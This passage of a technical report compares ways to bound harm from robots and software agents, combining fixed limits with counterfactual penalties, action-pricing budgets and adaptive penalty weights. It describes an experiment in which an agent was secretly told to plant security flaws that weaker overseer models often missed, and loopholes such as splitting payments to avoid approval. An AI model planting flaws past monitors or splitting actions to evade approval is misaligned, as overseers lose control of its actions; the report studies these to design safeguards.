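Here $V^{\varnothing}$ is the value expected if nobody deploys the agent, and $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. In the gridworld example, $V^{\varnothing}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0, so the threshold for $\eta = 0.5$ is 3.9.

About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already created, and 3.7 from the improvements they would make later. Leaving out the later improvements would lower the threshold to about 2.05. An agent with a performance of 3 would then pass, even though it had destroyed more than half of what people would have had without it. Marklund and colleagues intend the definition for theoretical analysis, and a hospital that wanted to apply it would have to estimate both values.

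### A fixed limit with a penalty inside it

The simplest way to combine the tests is to let a fixed limit rule out some actions and a counterfactual penalty choose among the rest. For the hospital robot, the procedure could be:

1. List the possible actions, including giving way.
2. Reject every action that would break a fixed limit, after allowing for sensor error.
3. For each remaining action, predict how much time the nurse would lose compared with a baseline chosen in advance, using the same chance events in both worlds.
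4. Choose the action with the highest task reward minus $\beta$ times her loss.
5. If step 2 leaves nothing, stop and call a member of staff.
6. Record the distances, the predicted loss and the version of the model.

The four cases from the start of the report show how this works. Let the baseline be an absent robot and let $\beta$ be 1 point per second. As before, the robot loses 5 points for giving way. The minimum distance of 0.5 m applies only while the robot is moving.

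| Case | Fixed limit | Penalty | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pass at 0.6 m while she waits 8 s | Permits it | 8 points, against a cost of 5 for giving way | Gives way |
| (b) Stay parked while she reaches to within 0.3 m | Permits it, because the robot is at rest | 0 | Stays parked |
| (c) Cut past at 0.3 m | Rejects it | Not needed | Chooses another action |
| (d) Pass at 1 m while she walks on | Permits it | 0 | Passes |

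The procedure gives a sensible answer in all four cases, but in (b) only because the limit exempts a robot at rest. With a plain 0.5 m rule, step 2 would reject staying parked and every small movement away from the nurse, so the robot would call for help each time a nurse fetched gloves.

The main advantage of this order is that a bad prediction can't lead the robot to break the limit. If the model wrongly predicts that the nurse in case (a) will lose only 3 s, the robot goes first and she waits 8 s. The wait is annoying, but no error in the model or in $\beta$ can make the robot choose to cut past her at 0.3 m. The hospital can therefore use instruments to check the part that prevents injuries, and leave smaller harms to a model that it can't fully check.

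The procedure also has the main weakness of hard limits, since a robot with a 100 N limit still couldn't pull the nurse out of the forklift's path. The most similar tested method is *SACSoN*, which combined a fixed distance with a counterfactual term. But *SACSoN* used both as penalties, so a large enough reward could outweigh either.

### A limit on the counterfactual quantity itself

A designer can also put a limit on the harm relative to the baseline. Yang, Sun and Zhao propose this for robots that are deciding whether to change plans. The baseline is the plan the robot already has. Let $A$ be the improvement in its total reward if it switches to a new plan under the same hidden conditions. The robot looks for the plan with the highest average $A$ (less a charge for uncertain predictions) among those that satisfy

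$$P(A < -\delta) \le \epsilon.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 2 points and $\epsilon$ is 5%. A new plan that gains 3 points on average fails if it loses more than 2 points in 12% of simulated situations, while one that gains 1 point on average passes if it loses that much in only 3%. The robot can always keep its present plan, because that plan loses nothing compared with itself.

Harm here means a loss of the robot's own reward. To protect a nurse, the designer has to include her interests in that reward, and a gain for the robot could then cancel a loss for her. Defining $A$ as the change in her outcome alone would be safer. The baseline also changes each time the robot changes plans, so several losses of just under 2 points each can add up without breaking the limit.

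A more basic problem is that data can't show whether the robot has kept such a limit. In the corridor with the 20 s and 30 s trips, the share of nurses who lose 10 s is 0% under Model 1 and 50% under Model 2, so the robot meets a 5% limit only under Model 1. A cautious hospital could use the highest share consistent with the data, but would then reject a robot that may never have delayed anybody.

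It could instead limit the average delay, which an experiment can measure. But in an average, time saved for one nurse can offset time lost by another. A hospital could reasonably accept this for delays of a few seconds, but not for injuries.

### A limit first, and a causal check before blame

The hospital can also check every encounter against the fixed limit and investigate causes only when the limit is broken. Suppose the robot has 10,000 encounters with people in a month and 40 of them break the 0.5 m rule. An investigator then has to reconstruct 40 encounters, which is much less work than predicting a baseline for all 10,000. The investigator also knows where each person was going and when they turned, which the robot had to predict at the time.

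*WhatIf* includes a calculation that could serve as the causal check. After an episode, the method searches for the action that would have done best under the actual conditions. The regret is how much better that action would have done than the one the robot took. If the regret is zero, no available action would have done better. If the reward includes harm to the nurse, the regret would be zero for the parked robot in case (b) and positive in case (c), where waiting would have spared her the fright.

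Whether a robot had a better option depends on when the reconstruction begins. In the case where a crowd pressed a man against a robot, the robot may have had no better option if the reconstruction starts when the crowd arrives, but it could have parked in an alcove if the reconstruction starts five minutes earlier.

With this combination, the hospital would never examine case (a), because an 8-second wait at 0.6 m doesn't set off the alarm. Each month, it could also review a random sample of 100 encounters without a breach, plus any that staff complained about. The sample would probably reveal a delay that affects one encounter in ten, but it could easily miss a delay that affects one in a thousand.

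### Software agents with a default fixed by contract

For software agents, Chen turns the comparison with a baseline into a budget. A program checks each action a language model proposes, such as a payment or a change to a database, before the action takes effect. An action needs a price only if, compared with doing nothing, it changes something the contract lists as external and the agent can't undo that change within fixed limits on time and cost. For example, a contract could exempt deleting a file that the agent can restore within a minute at no cost, but not sending an email, which the agent can't undo.

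Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, a companion paper with experiments, sorts actions into seven classes and gives each class its own default:

| Class of action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Reading data | The action itself |
| Adding data without changing any | The action itself |
| Payment up to a fixed cap | The action itself |
| Reversible change to existing data | Record what would change, without changing it |
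| Irreversible change, such as deleting a table | Log the proposal |
| Payment above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Commitment to an outside party | Pass it to a person |

The first three classes are free because the action and its default are the same. For the others, the charge is

$$\max\big(0,\; \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a_0})\big),$$

where $L_a$ is the loss that may follow from the action, $L_{a_0}$ is the loss that may follow from the default, and $\rho$ is a measure of risk. The maximum means that an agent can't earn back budget by reducing risk elsewhere, so it has nothing to gain from offsetting.

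Chen's usual choice for $\rho$ gives extra weight to bad outcomes:

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big].$$

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, while its default loses nothing. The average loss is $10, but the charge is about $540 when $\gamma$ is 0.01. If the budget is $600, the agent may take this action once. The remaining $60 doesn't cover a second one, so the program uses the default or asks a person.

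Chen proves that if the program never underestimates a charge, the true charges for all the actions it permits can't exceed the budget. If there is a 95% chance that every estimate is high enough, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. The guarantee covers the charges but not the actual losses, so the one permitted action in the example could still lose $1,000, which is more than the whole budget.

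He also proves that an agent can't save money by splitting an action into smaller ones, as long as the charge depends on the running total. Suppose the total charge is the square of the total exposure. One action of size 10 costs 100. Ten actions of size 1 cost 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also adds up to 100. If each action were charged separately, the ten would cost only 10. A rule like this would also stop the robot from lowering its charge by moving the wheelchair in sixty small pushes.

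The result applies only within one "underwriting boundary", such as one company's refunds over a month. An agent could still split its actions between sessions or companies unless the contract counts them together. The seven classes also seem to let an agent avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. With a cap of $100, a refund of $1,000 needs approval, but ten refunds of $100 each fall into a free class, so the contract needs a further rule that adds up small payments.

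*Insuring Every Action* tested a database, a refund service, and recordings of agents serving retail and airline customers. The budget needed to let through half of the agents' priced authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a factor of 22, so a budget that suits one setting may be useless in another. In a live test, three language models proposed changes to a real database, and no losses occurred at a low budget. This is weak evidence for the pricing, since a program that refused every risky action would also have had no losses. Chen left the effect of different payment caps for later work.

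He doesn't claim that the charges make an agent safer overall. An agent with no safer way to do its task may stop working, and the charges may push another agent towards worse outcomes elsewhere.

### Adjusting the penalty to an observed violation rate

Overman and Bayati's method combines the tests in a way that is easier to audit. After every step, it adjusts the weight on a counterfactual, AUP-style penalty. Its target is a fixed limit on the share of violations, which an auditor can check by counting them. If the overseers' scores are poor, the weight keeps rising until the agent falls back on the baseline action, so poor scores reduce performance but don't permanently raise the violation rate.

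They prove that after $n$ steps the violation rate is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. With $\bar\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the second term is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 3.7 after 300. A robot with a 5% target could therefore have a rate of 16% over its first 100 deliveries without contradicting the theorem. Besides a harmless baseline action, the proof requires the overseers' total penalty for every other action to be above zero.

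In a test on 300 software repairs, an agent wrote three versions of each repair. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough version. Ten weaker models then scored each version without being told what to look for.

| Rule for choosing a version | Repairs with the planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the simplest version (the baseline) | 0% | 12.0% |
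| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough version | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at a 5% target it solved only 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than the simplest version. The overseers apparently couldn't tell flawed repairs from good ones well enough to let many good ones through. The flaws were also planted, so the researchers knew exactly when a violation had occurred.

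In one of the text-based games, the agent broke ethical rules in 6.2% of steps with a 5% target and in 10.9% with a 10% target, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. Here the researchers counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful action available. The measure was therefore itself relative to a baseline, but that baseline was an action the agent could have chosen from the game's short list.

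Overman and Bayati also tried four different baseline actions in the software test, and the violation rate stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target each time. The choice of baseline is less open to manipulation here than in a plain harm score, because the weight responds to observed violations. A hospital could use the same method by counting breaches of the 0.5 m rule as violations and including the predicted delay to nurses in the penalty.

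If staff reported breaches late, the weight would adjust more slowly. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is better suited to controlling a long-run rate of breaches than to preventing rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a breach, which is too late if the first breach occurs when a robot pushes a patient down the stairs.
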